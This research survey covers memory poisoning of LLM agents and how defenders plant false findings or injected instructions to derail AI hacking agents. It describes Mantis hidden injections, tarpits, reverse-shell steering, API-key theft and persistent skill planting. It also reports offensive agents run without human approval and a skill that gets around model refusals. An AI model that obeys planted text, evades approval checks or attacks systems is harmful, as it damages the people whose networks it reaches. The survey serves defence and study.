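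### Approving the action separately

A planted entry does no harm through tools if the agent cannot take the action the entry calls for. The weakest way to impose this limit is a prohibition in the system prompt. Leong told two models not to follow email rules from memory and to use only addresses from the current request. GPT-5.1 followed these instructions in all 50 runs and GPT-4.1-mini in none.

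Stronger designs put the decision outside the model. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes systems that track where each value came from and restrict the use of untrusted data in sensitive tool calls. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a gate that checks a memory's authority just before a risky action, using the platform's records instead of the memory's wording. Watching for suspicious sequences of actions is less promising. Leong reports that a memory lookup followed by an outgoing email is also normal, and that a detector based on this sequence raised false alarms on 25 to 58% of harmless runs, depending on the model.

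Ma and colleagues' ZoneClaw applies the separation throughout an OpenClaw agent. It divides memory into a fixed policy written by the user, a trusted zone and an untrusted zone. One process reads outside content and can write only to the untrusted zone. Another carries out tasks and never sees that zone. A third checks untrusted claims against the policy and the trusted zone, and only it can move them into the trusted zone. Across four models and four kinds of attack, attacks succeeded in later sessions in 6 of 480 trials with ZoneClaw, down from 372 without it, and the agent completed the user's task in 458. The attacker's claims usually stayed in memory but had no authority over the agent's actions. The prototype enforces these roles through each process's context and list of permitted tools, not through the operating system.

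### Gaps between defenses

*MemPoison*, the benchmark that includes dormant entries, compares defenses on 1,227 cases and ten models. Five of the models date from 2024, but without a defense, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were no safer than the older models. For each type of attack, the table gives the share of cases in which the final answer matched the attacker's goal. The last column gives the share answered correctly without an attack.

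| Defense | One false entry (%) | Split across entries (%) | Dormant entry (%) | Correct without attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 94.4 |
| Consistency check at write | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 93.7 |
| Model as judge at write | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 93.8 |
| Source reliability at recall | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| Combination | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 93.8 |

The consistency check caught most single false entries but missed many whose harm depended on other entries or on a later task. Ranking by source reliability helped against split attacks, probably because the agent had to recall several planted entries together, but it had little effect on other attacks. The combination did best but still failed in about one case in nine. The researchers conclude that no single family of defenses covers every stage. None of the tested defenses restricted the agent's tools, so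 the benchmark doesn't measure how much limiting them at the act step would help.

### The cost in ordinary use

Most of an agent's work involves no attack, but a memory defense has to process all of it. In September 2026, Bhowmik measured the effect on harmless work by running four defenses on long, attack-free conversations with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each run had 750 conversation turns and 255 questions, and Bhowmik repeated each condition three times.

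| Defense | Extra tokens (%) | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Search for known attack phrases | 0 | none |
| Source check | 0 | none |
| Model screens each turn before storage | 1.5 | 0.4% of turns |
| Model judges each memory at recall | 3.0 | 2.2% of recalled memories |
| All four | 4.5 | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of recalled memories |

No defense detectably reduced the accuracy of the answers, though a loss of one or two percentage points could have gone undetected. An earlier version reported a 4.4-point loss from the judge at recall, but about two-thirds of that arose because the judge condition and the baseline ran on different models. The source check had nothing to filter, because every turn was treated as coming from the user.

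The judge at recall withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. In a sample of 50 removed memories, only 2 had content that justified removal. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but removing them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only 3 cases. The judge received each memory without the question or the conversation it came from, which probably explains many of the mistakes. A missing fact might cause more problems for an agent that takes actions than for one that answers questions.

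In the MemPoison benchmark, a standard filter for improbable text reduced correct answers from 94.4% to 61.3% when there was no attack. With the filter in place, 58.6% of attacks still succeeded.

The operator of an offensive agent would face a different trade-off. The agent has few trusted records to check what it reads on a target's machines against, so a design like ZoneClaw would leave most of its findings without authority. The operator could let the agent use those findings freely within one engagement and review them before any carry over to the next. The review would add another chance to catch a planted entry, but it would take up a person's time after every engagement.

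## Offensive agents with memory in the intrusions of 2026

Defenders can plant an entry in an intruding agent's memory only if the agent keeps a memory and saves some text from its targets there. Some agents used in the intrusions of 2026 did both. In the clearest case, an espionage group's agents saved what they found in one round of scanning and used it to extend the target list for the next. For other groups, investigators found software that supports memory, or files whose names suggest it, but little evidence of what the agents stored.

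### A hacking agent that exposed its own files

In July 2026, Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking operator who ran a DeepSeek model through Hermes Agent and gave it tasks over the messaging app Telegram. Unit 42 could study the operation because the agent mistakenly started a file server in the operator's home directory instead of a separate folder. Anyone on the internet could read the configuration files, access keys, target lists and session logs.

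The logs cover one session from May 7. Unit 42 found no instructions from the operator after the initial task. The agent downloaded a published exploit for the software Langflow and used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems, to find 84 servers running it. It identified one vulnerable server, but that server's settings blocked the exploit. The agent concluded that probably none of the 84 was exploitable and looked for a more widely used product.

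The agent then searched GitHub for recent exploits, sorted them by number of stars, and chose one for n8n, a workflow automation tool. FOFA listed 25,209 n8n systems in China. The agent sampled about 100, probed about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The exploit also needed an upload form that worked without a login, and the agent found none. The recovered session ends there, without a compromise.

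The operator and the agent together tried to exploit more than 460 targets. The only confirmed successes came when the operator worked manually, stealing data from three organizations and running commands on 11 notebook servers.

The agent did not break into anything, but it made the kind of judgment that could carry over into later tasks. It dismissed Langflow entirely after one failed attempt and finding few installations. If it stored that conclusion as a lesson, it might skip Langflow at later targets where the exploit would have worked. Outsiders also control much of the evidence it relied on. A server's owner decides what version number the server reports, and anyone with a GitHub account can star an exploit.

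Unit 42 concludes that the operator built the environment to keep successful procedures and reuse them across sessions. The operator had equipped Hermes with three skills for attacks: one that came with Hermes and helps get around a model's refusals, a custom one for exploiting exposed web terminals, and another custom one for searching FOFA. Unit 42 attributes this customization to the operator and does not report that the agent wrote any skill from its own experience.

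Unit 42 did not list a memory file among the material it recovered. The agent may not have had one, or Unit 42 may have left it off the list. There was only one autonomous session to examine, so the logs could not have shown the agent applying a lesson from one session in another.

### Hermes inside Thailand's Ministry of Finance

*Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) describes a second Hermes operation, which the security company Hunt.io and the researcher Bob Diachenko found the same month. Between July 9 and 13, a server in Hong Kong exposed 585 files of attack code and stolen credentials. The operator had already compromised several of the ministry's systems and was running Hermes in "YOLO mode", which removes requests for human approval.

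Five log files record the agent's work. Two cover its runs of LinPEAS, a script that looks for ways to gain higher privileges on a machine. Two others list programs, containers and files. The fifth records a search through a web directory of the Permanent Secretary's office that held office documents and personnel records going back to 2012. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* adds that the investigators found no sign of data theft and did not link the operation to a known group, though several indicators suggested Chinese-speaking operators.

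These logs are the best evidence that a target's text reaches an unattended offensive agent. They consist largely of output from the ministry's machines, and its defenders could have changed what some of the agent's commands returned. For instance, if they had added a fake document to the web directory, the search would presumably have returned it along with the real ones.

The logs do not show what the agent saved. Hunt.io notes that Hermes accumulates memory across sessions, but that is a general description of the software, not evidence that anything from the ministry entered this agent's memory.

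Hunt.io also searched for other exposed Hermes installations. It found about 5,900 records of the Hermes web interface in a month of scanning data, and 575 results for the folder where Hermes writes its output. The first figure counts observations, not separate installations, and Hermes has many legitimate users, so neither figure gives the number of intruders.

Exposed files could still help a defender. They might reveal the intruder's model, which an attacker must know to use InjecMEM, or later targets, whose names could supply the victim term that MINJA needs. Both investigations began with reading files that an intruder had left open, but editing those files would be hack-back.

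### How Hermes could carry a target's text forward

According to the Nous Research documentation, Hermes saves memory entries without approval by default and loads them when the next session starts. Its scan for known injection patterns would probably miss a false technical finding, such as a note that a particular product is never worth attacking. Operators can require approval for each save, but an operator who has turned off approval for dangerous commands seems unlikely to want approval for notes.

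Carryover also depends on whether the operator keeps a separate memory for each target. If successive engagements share one memory, an entry saved at the first target is in the prompt at the second. Neither Unit 42's file list nor the five logs from the Thai case show which arrangement the operators used.

A model's willingness to help with hacking is a poor guide to whether it will save planted text. Unit 42 believes the operator settled on DeepSeek because it has few safety controls, and OpenAI confirmed that its own safeguards had refused requests and led it to disable an account probably linked to the campaign. Yet in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 saved and followed action-steering entries at nearly the same rates.

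### Agents that kept a memory of the campaign

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the most direct account of offensive agents using memory. It describes GTG-10007, Anthropic's name for a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably living in Changsha, who targeted about fifty organizations. The group used Claude to run much of the operation, so Anthropic could examine the work directly instead of relying on files left on a server.

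The group's agents saved target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each engagement and standing instructions, so that a new session could resume a campaign where the last one had stopped. Information from victims and orders from the operator were therefore stored in the same memory. Anthropic does not say whether the agents could tell them apart. According to Ma and colleagues, planted notes had authority in OpenClaw because it made no such distinction.

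One of the group's workflows comes close to the full path a planted entry would need:

1. Agents searched for exposed systems in a chosen sector and identified the software on each one.
2. They compared the results with known vulnerabilities to find possible ways in.
3. The findings went into a persistent project memory and expanded the set of targets for the next round.

The agents' findings at one set of organizations therefore helped determine which organizations they examined next. A target has some influence over these findings because its servers supply the details that scanning tools read. Anthropic describes ordinary findings and reports no attempt by a target to exploit the workflow. A person might also catch a bad entry, since Anthropic found that humans were still heavily involved in choosing targets.

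The group's agents that researched new vulnerabilities would have been harder to mislead. They built a knowledge base about network equipment, formed hypotheses from it, wrote exploits and tested them on copies of the product in a lab. The operators also told agents hunting for vulnerabilities to require evidence. If a decoy had planted a false claim about how a product works, the lab test would probably have exposed it.

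Other groups reuse procedures but don't let the agent write them. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 ran much of its phishing through Claude Code skills, which are files of reusable instructions, and its human operator stepped in mainly to revise them. Planted text would have to persuade that operator to change a skill file.

### Graphiti and Recon

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) names Graphiti as the memory system that a suspected China-linked group paired with the offensive framework Hexstrike. The group used the two together against a Japanese technology company and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. Graphiti stores facts as a graph of things and the relations between them. The graph kept a lasting record of the systems exposed to attack, and the agent could switch between scanning tools on its own. Google does not make clear whether the group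 used one graph for both targets.

In the MemoryDojo experiments, Graphiti stored planted text in nearly every run, but its searches often failed to return it. Those agents did everyday tasks, however, while an intruder's graph consists mainly of short facts about hosts and services. A planted entry in that form might survive better than the instructions Yang and colleagues used.

Google published its next report in the series, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, on September 8, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). According to CyberInsider's summary, the report describes Recon, a reconnaissance platform that Google found on an exposed server. Recon's directories contained a file called KNOWLEDGE.md, a folder called memory and components of OpenClaw. The platform later appeared as a working dashboard that could organize and test more than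 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services.

The file names suggest that Recon's agents kept notes between tasks. If they used OpenClaw's standard memory files, those notes would load at the start of every session. But the names do not show whether the operator or the agents wrote the notes, or whether the notes contained anything learned from a victim.

The difference matters because operators also write reusable files in advance. In another case from the same Google report, an intruder gave agents playbooks that told them how to manage scans and recover from errors. The agents reused these procedures throughout and stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours. However, a playbook written before the attack contains nothing from the target unless an agent can later edit it.

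### ARTEX and its shared graph

ARTEX is the most widely reported offensive framework of late 2026. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), the operator supplies a target and an objective, a planning agent divides the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. As they work, the framework records systems, findings and progress in a graph that the agents share.

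A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub for authorized security testing. Cisco Talos dates the release to July 2026, while Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, gives August. The developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and eventually removed the code, but copies still circulate. The FBI's November 13 alert cites a count of more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX consoles and reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

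Both criminals and spies use ARTEX. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that use it, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, which Microsoft associates with China and North Korea respectively. Another, the financially motivated Storm-3358, began using ARTEX against financial organizations in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026).

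The FBI found that most of the intruders' ARTEX installations it analyzed ran Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash often saved a planted rule and followed it later. Those experiments used OpenClaw and Claude Code, not ARTEX, whose graph may accept or present text differently.

Cisco Talos describes the graph as serving the task the operator has set, so it is memory within an engagement. It can still spread a false finding. If one worker wrongly records that a server holds administrator credentials, the planner may send other workers there, though none of them has read the text behind the claim. The effect would end with the engagement unless the operator kept the graph for the next one.

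Some of the research designs surveyed by Peng and colleagues keep memory across engagements, but that memory is useful only if it still applies to a new target. A record of one network's addresses is of little use on the next. A defender who wanted a planted instruction to carry over would therefore have to influence the agent's lessons about common products or techniques, which the agent probably writes less often than such records.

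The boundary between the two kinds of memory is not always clear. According to the FBI, ARTEX agents can map the trust relationships between organizations and break in through a weaker supplier. One task can therefore involve several victims. Text that an agent reads on the supplier's network could influence its attack on the customer even if the agent keeps no memory after the task ends.

### From one victim to the next

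Intruders use what they take from one victim against another. Anthropic reports that members of the ShinyHunters extortion group stole an AI access key from one organization and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Another ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that intruders have used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets, and that agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the organizations that owned them.

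In these cases, the intruders reused credentials and access, which work regardless of what an agent remembers. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, provides a clearer example of a reused lesson. It planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then disclosed its credentials. The group later used the same infrastructure to attack about thirty AI companies in about four days, repeating one successful method against all of them with small changes.

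The case shows that a method learned at one target can be used against many others within days. Anthropic does not say whether the agents' memory or the operator carried the method between companies, so the case is not evidence that an agent's persistent memory was responsible. If the operator carried it, a false lesson would have to fool a person as well as a model.

GTG-50020 also had a check that could catch some planted entries. In one workflow, its agents' findings went into a report only after a second test confirmed that they gave working access. A false password or an invented vulnerability would usually fail this test. A false negative, such as an entry saying that a working method fails, would be less likely to be tested, because an agent has little reason to retry a method already recorded as ruled out.

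## Mantis: instructions planted in a decoy's replies

An attacking AI agent must read its target's replies to choose its next step. Mantis, a system described in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), puts prompt injections in those replies. It worked in about 95% of runs on 2024 models. Newer models recognize such injections much more often, so several later defenses rely on something other than an explicit instruction.

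### Decoys and activation events

The researchers assumed the defender does not know which model the intruder uses, the intruder's goal, or which of the defender's own services has a flaw. Mantis therefore adds decoys beside the real services, including a file server that lets anyone log in anonymously and a web login page that an intruder can bypass with SQL injection, a common attack on databases. The login page shows a database error by default, so an agent is likely to try that attack. Mantis can also hide a note in the web server's header to tell agents that the service is vulnerable.

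The decoys send no injected text until an agent exploits one of them, which Pasquini and colleagues call an activation event. An agent triggers this event by logging in anonymously to the file server, or by getting past the web page's login or extracting the database. Mantis then adds the injected text to the decoy's next reply.

Waiting for this event gives the defender evidence of hostile intent, so an ordinary visitor to the web page never receives the text. An anonymous login is weaker evidence, since some public file servers offer it. Waiting also makes the agent easier to steer, because the defender can present the text as the last step of an attack that is going well. The researchers found that this worked better than ordering the agent to ignore its earlier instructions.

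Mantis hides the planted instructions from a person looking at the same reply. For terminals, it surrounds the text with control codes that make it invisible. On web pages, it also puts the text inside a comment, which browsers do not display. The agent receives the raw output, including the hidden text. An operator could presumably still find the text by searching the agent's raw logs.

### Trapping the agent or entering its machine

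Mantis can try to waste the agent's time by injecting text that sends it to a file server with an endless tree of folders. Each time the agent opens a folder, Mantis creates new ones inside it, with names that suggest passwords or keys, and repeats the instruction to keep looking. In the tests, agents inside this "tarpit" kept going deeper without turning back.

Mantis can also list thousands of folders at once, which raises the operator's costs if the model's provider charges by the amount of text. The increase depends on how the agent keeps a record of its work during the attack. PentestGPTAuto, which puts its most recent results back into each prompt, cost more to run than AutoPenAgent, which summarizes them. HackingBuddyGPT cost little because it cuts off text beyond a set length.

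The more aggressive aim is to make the agent open a reverse shell, a connection through which the defender can run commands on the agent's machine. Models often rejected a direct instruction to do this because such commands are a familiar sign of an attack. Telling the agent to fetch and run a script from the defender's server worked more reliably. Hacking back in this way carries legal risks for the defender, and the agent's operator can limit the damage by running the agent in a sandbox.

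### What the 2024 tests measured

Pasquini and colleagues tested these three agents, mainly with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three "very easy" practice machines from the training platform HackTheBox, each containing a secret string for the agent to find. They ran each combination ten times, with a limit of 30 rounds. They counted a run as a success for Mantis only if the agent failed to find the string and took the action the injected text was meant to trigger.

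Without Mantis, the agents found the string in 6 to 10 of every 10 runs. With Mantis, they found it in less than 3% of runs. The paper reports that Mantis succeeded in about 95.4% of runs, although its main results, from 450 runs, add up to just under 95%. A run counts as a success only if the agent finds the decoy, exploits it, reads the text and follows it, all within one session.

The test was demanding for Mantis because the targets were easy, and an agent needed fewer than six actions on average to break into an undefended machine. Mantis failed mostly when the agent never received the planted instructions. An agent might send a malformed attack to the decoy web login, give up and move on to the real vulnerable service. The decoy file server was more reliable because logging in anonymously is simple. The researchers also tried two harder machines, but the agent failed on those even without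 Mantis, so these tests could not show any added protection.

### Text that arrives with the first scan

In *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, a Cambridge master's thesis, Heckel (2024) delivered the text earlier in the attack by putting it in the banner of a fake remote-login server. A banner is the short identification that a service sends to anyone who connects, and the agent read this one when it scanned the network.

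Heckel compared three kinds of text. One told the agent that its actions were wrong and that it should stop. Another told it to run a command. The third claimed that the server had a vulnerability and pointed to a fake exploit that would give the defender access to the agent's machine. The table shows successes out of three trials, first without and then with a warning to the agent that scan results might contain injections.

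| Injected text | Llama 3 405B | Mistral Large 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to stop | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Command to run | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 0 |
| Fake exploit | 1.5 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 |

Llama did worse on the fake exploit partly because it tended to inspect the downloaded script and run out of steps before executing it. Three trials are too few for reliable rates, but GPT-4o's results are suggestive. Once warned, it rejected the command every time but still ran the fake exploit every time. The exploit looked like a useful discovery rather than an instruction from an unknown source.

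The banner's disadvantage is that it goes to everyone who scans the server, so a researcher surveying the internet with an agent would receive the same text as a criminal. Mantis avoids this by planting its instructions only after an activation event that separates intruders from others.

### Newer agents recognize the injection

Filters in the harness can stop injections that the filters' designers know about. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested this on CAI, an open-source framework for security testing. A malicious web server tried to make the CAI agent leak data or give the server's owner control of the tester's machine. The researchers tried 14 versions of the attack ten times each. Without protection, 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded.

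The researchers then made the harness search web replies for injection patterns, label outside text as data, block certain scripts and use a model to screen suspicious input. With these protections in place, none of 140 attempts succeeded, and the checks added about 12 milliseconds of delay. However, the researchers designed the protections around the attacks they tested, each of which had beaten an earlier set of protections. A defender with new wording might do better, as Pulipaka and colleagues found when they adapted their memory attacks to each defense.

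Models have also become better at spotting injections. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) put a published injection into a decoy service that offered deployment keys, to try to get agents to report their model and harness. They tested Claude Opus 5, two GLM-5.3 models and two DeepSeek-V4 models. In 30 runs, no agent revealed its real model, although agents sent blank or false answers 27 times.

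Every agent called the text a prompt injection during its attack. The agents told their operators about the injection but kept attacking. In 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers analyzed for this, the agent also concluded that the machine was a trap, so a failed injection can expose the decoy. If an agent with persistent memory saved a warning about the injection, the same trick would presumably be less likely to work on it at the next target.

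This test used one well-known injection word for word, so it does not show that the models would recognize a new one. In another version, the decoy required the agent to name its model as part of the connection procedure. Agents gave the correct name in 14 of 15 runs, and none treated the request as hostile during the attack. The forged reasoning in Ye and colleagues' experiments exploited a similar weakness.

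### Traps without an explicit instruction

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference, describes 15 defensive techniques, most of which do not use prompt injection. Some hide valuable systems behind misleading information. Others trap the agent in loops or identify it with honeytokens, which are fake credentials or records whose later use reveals whoever took them. The researchers' open-source tool, CHeaT, adds these defences to existing files and network services. The researchers also searched models' vocabularies for "token landmines", rare tokens that make the models produce nonsense.

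The techniques protected all 11 practice machines in tests. This 100% rate is not directly comparable with the Mantis result, because protecting a machine only requires the attack to fail, while Mantis also had to make the agent do something specific.

By June 2026, Mantis's lead author had reached a similar view, and Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) describe injections in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* as mostly ineffective against modern models and defenses. Their new system, BlackSea, uses booby-trapped files that the agent has a reason to open. In one setup, a decoy web server exposes encrypted password files, the only program that can read them, and a log that leaks the master password. The agent's obvious next step is to download and run the program.

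The program works as advertised but contains a deliberate bug. One of the password files exploits that bug to run the defender's commands on the agent's side. Agents powered by frontier models usually inspected the program before running it, but found nothing wrong because the bug is an ordinary programming mistake and the program contains no openly malicious code.

The team tested three such decoys on six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They rebuilt the prompts and tools of ten offensive agents in a common test framework instead of running the original software. The booby-trapped file ran in 176 of 180 attempts (97.8%). In the other four, the model refused the penetration test at the outset.

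BlackSea shows that an agent that resists injected instructions can still be deceived. But like Mantis's counterattack, it reaches into the intruder's machine. AgentTrap, another 2026 system, tries to keep the agent inside the decoy by giving it consistent false replies.

### Context bombs

A defender can also use a model's safety training against an attack. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes short texts about forbidden subjects, which the company hides in a decoy secret such as a fake password. When an agent reads the secret, the model or its provider may refuse to continue. Text about sensitive biological topics stopped Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Text about topics politically sensitive in China often stopped Chinese models running on Chinese services.

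Tracebit, which sells decoys, tested five models in 152 attacks on a purpose-built Amazon cloud account. The agents started with low privileges and could take any of ten routes to greater access. The table gives the share of runs that reached each outcome.

| Outcome | No decoy (%) | Context bomb (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator access | 57 | 5 |
| Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36 | 1 |
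| At least one attack route completed | 91 | 15 |

The comparison runs had no decoy, so the results do not separate the effect of the text from the effect of an extra secret in the account, though a single harmless secret seems unlikely to explain differences this large. Tracebit had to test many candidate texts, because text that caused a refusal on its own mostly failed once the agent had read tens of thousands of tokens. In many cases, adding familiar injection wording improved the candidates.

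The decoy is useful even when the agent continues, because reading the secret alerts the defender. Every run that completed an attack route also set off an alert. But in Tracebit's earlier tests, alerts alone had given defenders a head start of only about eight minutes (Cox, 2026, *Context bombs*). Agents in those tests were also less likely to do the worst damage when warned about possible deception, so an operator could weaken decoys by adding a one-line warning to the agent's prompt.

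Tracebit has since returned to an idea close to the Mantis tarpit. Its *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) covers 773 tests of nine techniques on seven models, and measures how much of the attacker's time and money the techniques use up. Some of them draw the agent into wasted work instead of stopping it.

### Do attackers use models without these protections?

Context bombs depend on a model's refusals, so they work only on agents with guardrails, as Schneier (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections for Defense*. He expects more attackers to run local models without guardrails. Tracebit had not tested models with their refusals removed. Its results for Chinese models may depend partly on the provider's filters, which an operator could avoid by running the open weights elsewhere.

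The spread of unguarded models could help Mantis. In 2024, safety training was one reason models rejected direct instructions to open a reverse shell, and a model without that training might follow them. Attackers also choose models because they don't refuse requests, as Unit 42 concluded about the operator who ran DeepSeek through Hermes. Old or weak models may therefore remain vulnerable to the 2024 attack even if the best models are not.

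But a model that will attack a network can still detect instructions planted by the network's owner. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the model family common in intruders' ARTEX installations, detected the published injection in the *Say Shibboleth* test, though it often saved the hidden rules in Huang and colleagues' experiments. These results suggest that a defender would do better with text that resembles a normal finding or routine rule than with a command.

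The Mantis researchers expected attackers to adapt, for example by filtering out known wording or telling the agent to avoid known decoys. They argued that attackers might also have to put a person back in charge of the agent, which would make attacks slower and more expensive. Defenders could still benefit from this even if the injections rarely worked.

### What happens after the session

None of these success rates measures whether planted instructions carry into later tasks. Heckel proposed two ways to make them carry over but tested neither. A script that the agent had downloaded could keep feeding it injections until they entered its long-term memory. A defender could also attack storage shared by several of an intruder's agents, so that text from one agent reaches the others.

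BlackSea's developers examined 12 open-source offensive tools and found that nine keep memory between sessions. They also describe how a defender who already controls the part that runs the agent's commands can plant a skill in one of them, RedAmon. RedAmon loads the skill at the start of every later session and puts its description into the prompt before each request. The skill survives even if the operator rebuilds the software's containers.

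Pasquini and colleagues call this "soft persistence" because it still depends on the model following the stored text. They give no success rate for it. It requires hack-back, since the defender must first run code on the operator's side. A decoy's reply would avoid that step if the agent itself saved the text to memory.

Mantis would have been a natural way to test whether planted instructions carry into an agent's later tasks, but its experiments covered only one attack at a time. Pasquini and colleagues describe their agents' memory as recent results, summaries and a scratchpad for the current attack. One purpose of the tarpit was to keep an agent from moving on to other targets, but the tests included no other target. To measure carryover, the researchers would have needed to let an agent with persistent memory finish with the decoy, start a new session against a different machine, and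 check whether the injected text still affected the agent's actions.

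## AgentTrap and shadow copies: false findings that offensive agents believe

Mantis sent an attacking agent instructions, which newer models often recognize as an attack. Several systems from 2026 instead give the agent false information about its target, such as a fake password or an invented database. The agent usually treats this information like any other discovery and decides for itself what to do with it. False findings also suit an attack on memory, because offensive agents tend to save what they discover. In one study, the ARTEX framework carried records from one attack into later ones, although the researchers had not planned to test this.

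### When a false fact is convincing

*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed traps with a decoy that grows as the agent explores it. The agent PentestGPT, running on each of four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, attacked 15 web applications from CVE-Bench, a benchmark built on real, published vulnerabilities. With three attempts at each of the 60 combinations of model and application, the agent succeeded in 29. It still succeeded in 29 when the researchers planted 13 fixed traps in advance, including injected instructions, fake accounts and misleading files.

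The agent ignored six of the traps, including the injected instructions, because they had nothing to do with what it was investigating. It tried five others, such as fake login accounts, and dropped them after one or two checks. It set aside the other two in favor of stronger evidence from the real target. A false fact can therefore fail as easily as an instruction if it is irrelevant or the agent's checks disprove it.

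AgentSnare avoids both problems by building the decoy around the agent's actions. When the agent opens a file that does not exist yet, a small language model writes contents that fit the agent's earlier commands. Ordinary software checks those contents against a record of everything the decoy has already shown. If a fake configuration file names a database, the agent can query that database and find matching details.

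With AgentSnare in place, the agent exploited none of the 60 combinations, even though it could still reach the real vulnerabilities. It claimed to have completed its task 724 times, and 648 of those claims (89.5%) relied on evidence from the decoy.

### AgentTrap: getting the agent's own key

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) uses false information to take the attacking agent's API key, the secret that identifies its operator's account to the model provider. The decoy is an endpoint, an address in a web application that accepts requests. Normal users have no reason to visit it, but an agent can find it while scanning.

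A language model writes the decoy's replies, using the state of the real application to keep them plausible. The first replies give only weak signs of a vulnerability, and the signs get stronger as the agent's requests become more targeted. Once the agent is clearly pursuing the decoy, the model writes that privileged access requires an API key. An agent that believes this searches its own machine for a key and sends it.

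The researchers tested eight publicly available agents on an application with one real SQL injection flaw and one decoy. They ran each agent on two models, three times per setting, for a total of 48 runs per defense.

| Defense | Real target breached | Agent's API key obtained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 48 (95.8%) | not applicable |
| Fixed false reply | 44 of 48 (91.7%) | 0 of 48 |
| Changing replies, key request after three interactions | 43 of 48 (89.6%) | 5 of 48 (10.4%) |
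| AgentTrap | 38 of 48 (79.2%) | 9 of 48 (18.8%) |

All nine keys came from two agents, CAI and PentestAgent. AgentTrap reduced the number of breaches by eight, and these two agents accounted for six of those eight. It barely affected the other six agents, which breached the target in 35 of 36 runs without a defense and in 33 of 36 with AgentTrap.

The results also depended on the model. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, CAI and PentestAgent gave up the key in all six runs and never breached the real target. On the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they gave up the key in three of six runs and breached the target in five. CAI's instructions tell the model to check replies for malicious content, but the model still sent the key when the request looked like a missing part of the exploit.

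Three of the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, which recognized the attempt to collect credentials and refused. Strix used the same DeepSeek models as CAI, but it runs its tools in a sandbox with no access to the key, so it could not have revealed it. Pentest-ai and PentAGI also ran on DeepSeek models without revealing their keys, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why. The results for individual agents are rough because the test used a single flaw and three runs per combination.

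A sandbox like the one in Strix protects the key but not the agent's memory. The agent has to bring its findings out of the sandbox to use them, so any false findings come out too.

### Moving the attacker to a copy

AgentSnare and AgentTrap protect the real application only while the agent prefers the decoy. In November 2026, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, described a defense that takes the choice away by moving a confirmed attacker to a copy of the application. It works as follows:

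1. Before any attack, a Claude Opus 4.8 agent reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places where an attack is likely. Another designs decoy pages, fake endpoints and honeytokens.
2. A router watches each client's requests. A known attack pattern, or a burst of requests for pages that don't exist, makes the client a suspect.
3. The router confirms the client as an attacker if it uses a honeytoken, opens a decoy or attacks one of the predicted places.
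4. From then on, the router sends all the client's new requests to the shadow copy, which has its own storage and a fake secret.

The researchers tested this defense on the 40 critical tasks in CVE-Bench and on 20 new tasks they had not used in designing it. They also tested an extended version, in which a model adds decoys during the attack and the router confirms attackers sooner. The table shows how many real applications each attacker compromised. ARTEX ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

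| Attacker | Applications | No defense | Planned decoys and routing | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX | 20 (new) | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The Opus results come from the conditions the researchers used to develop the defense, so the ARTEX results are the better test. On the original 40 applications, only 31 of ARTEX's runs against the planned decoys were valid. ARTEX used a forbidden web tool in seven others, and two applications failed to start properly.

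Across both sets, 30 applications had a valid run and had also been compromised by ARTEX without a defense. For zero compromises in n runs, the upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 11.6% for n = 30. The true compromise rate could therefore be well above zero, but it is very unlikely to be near the rate without a defense.

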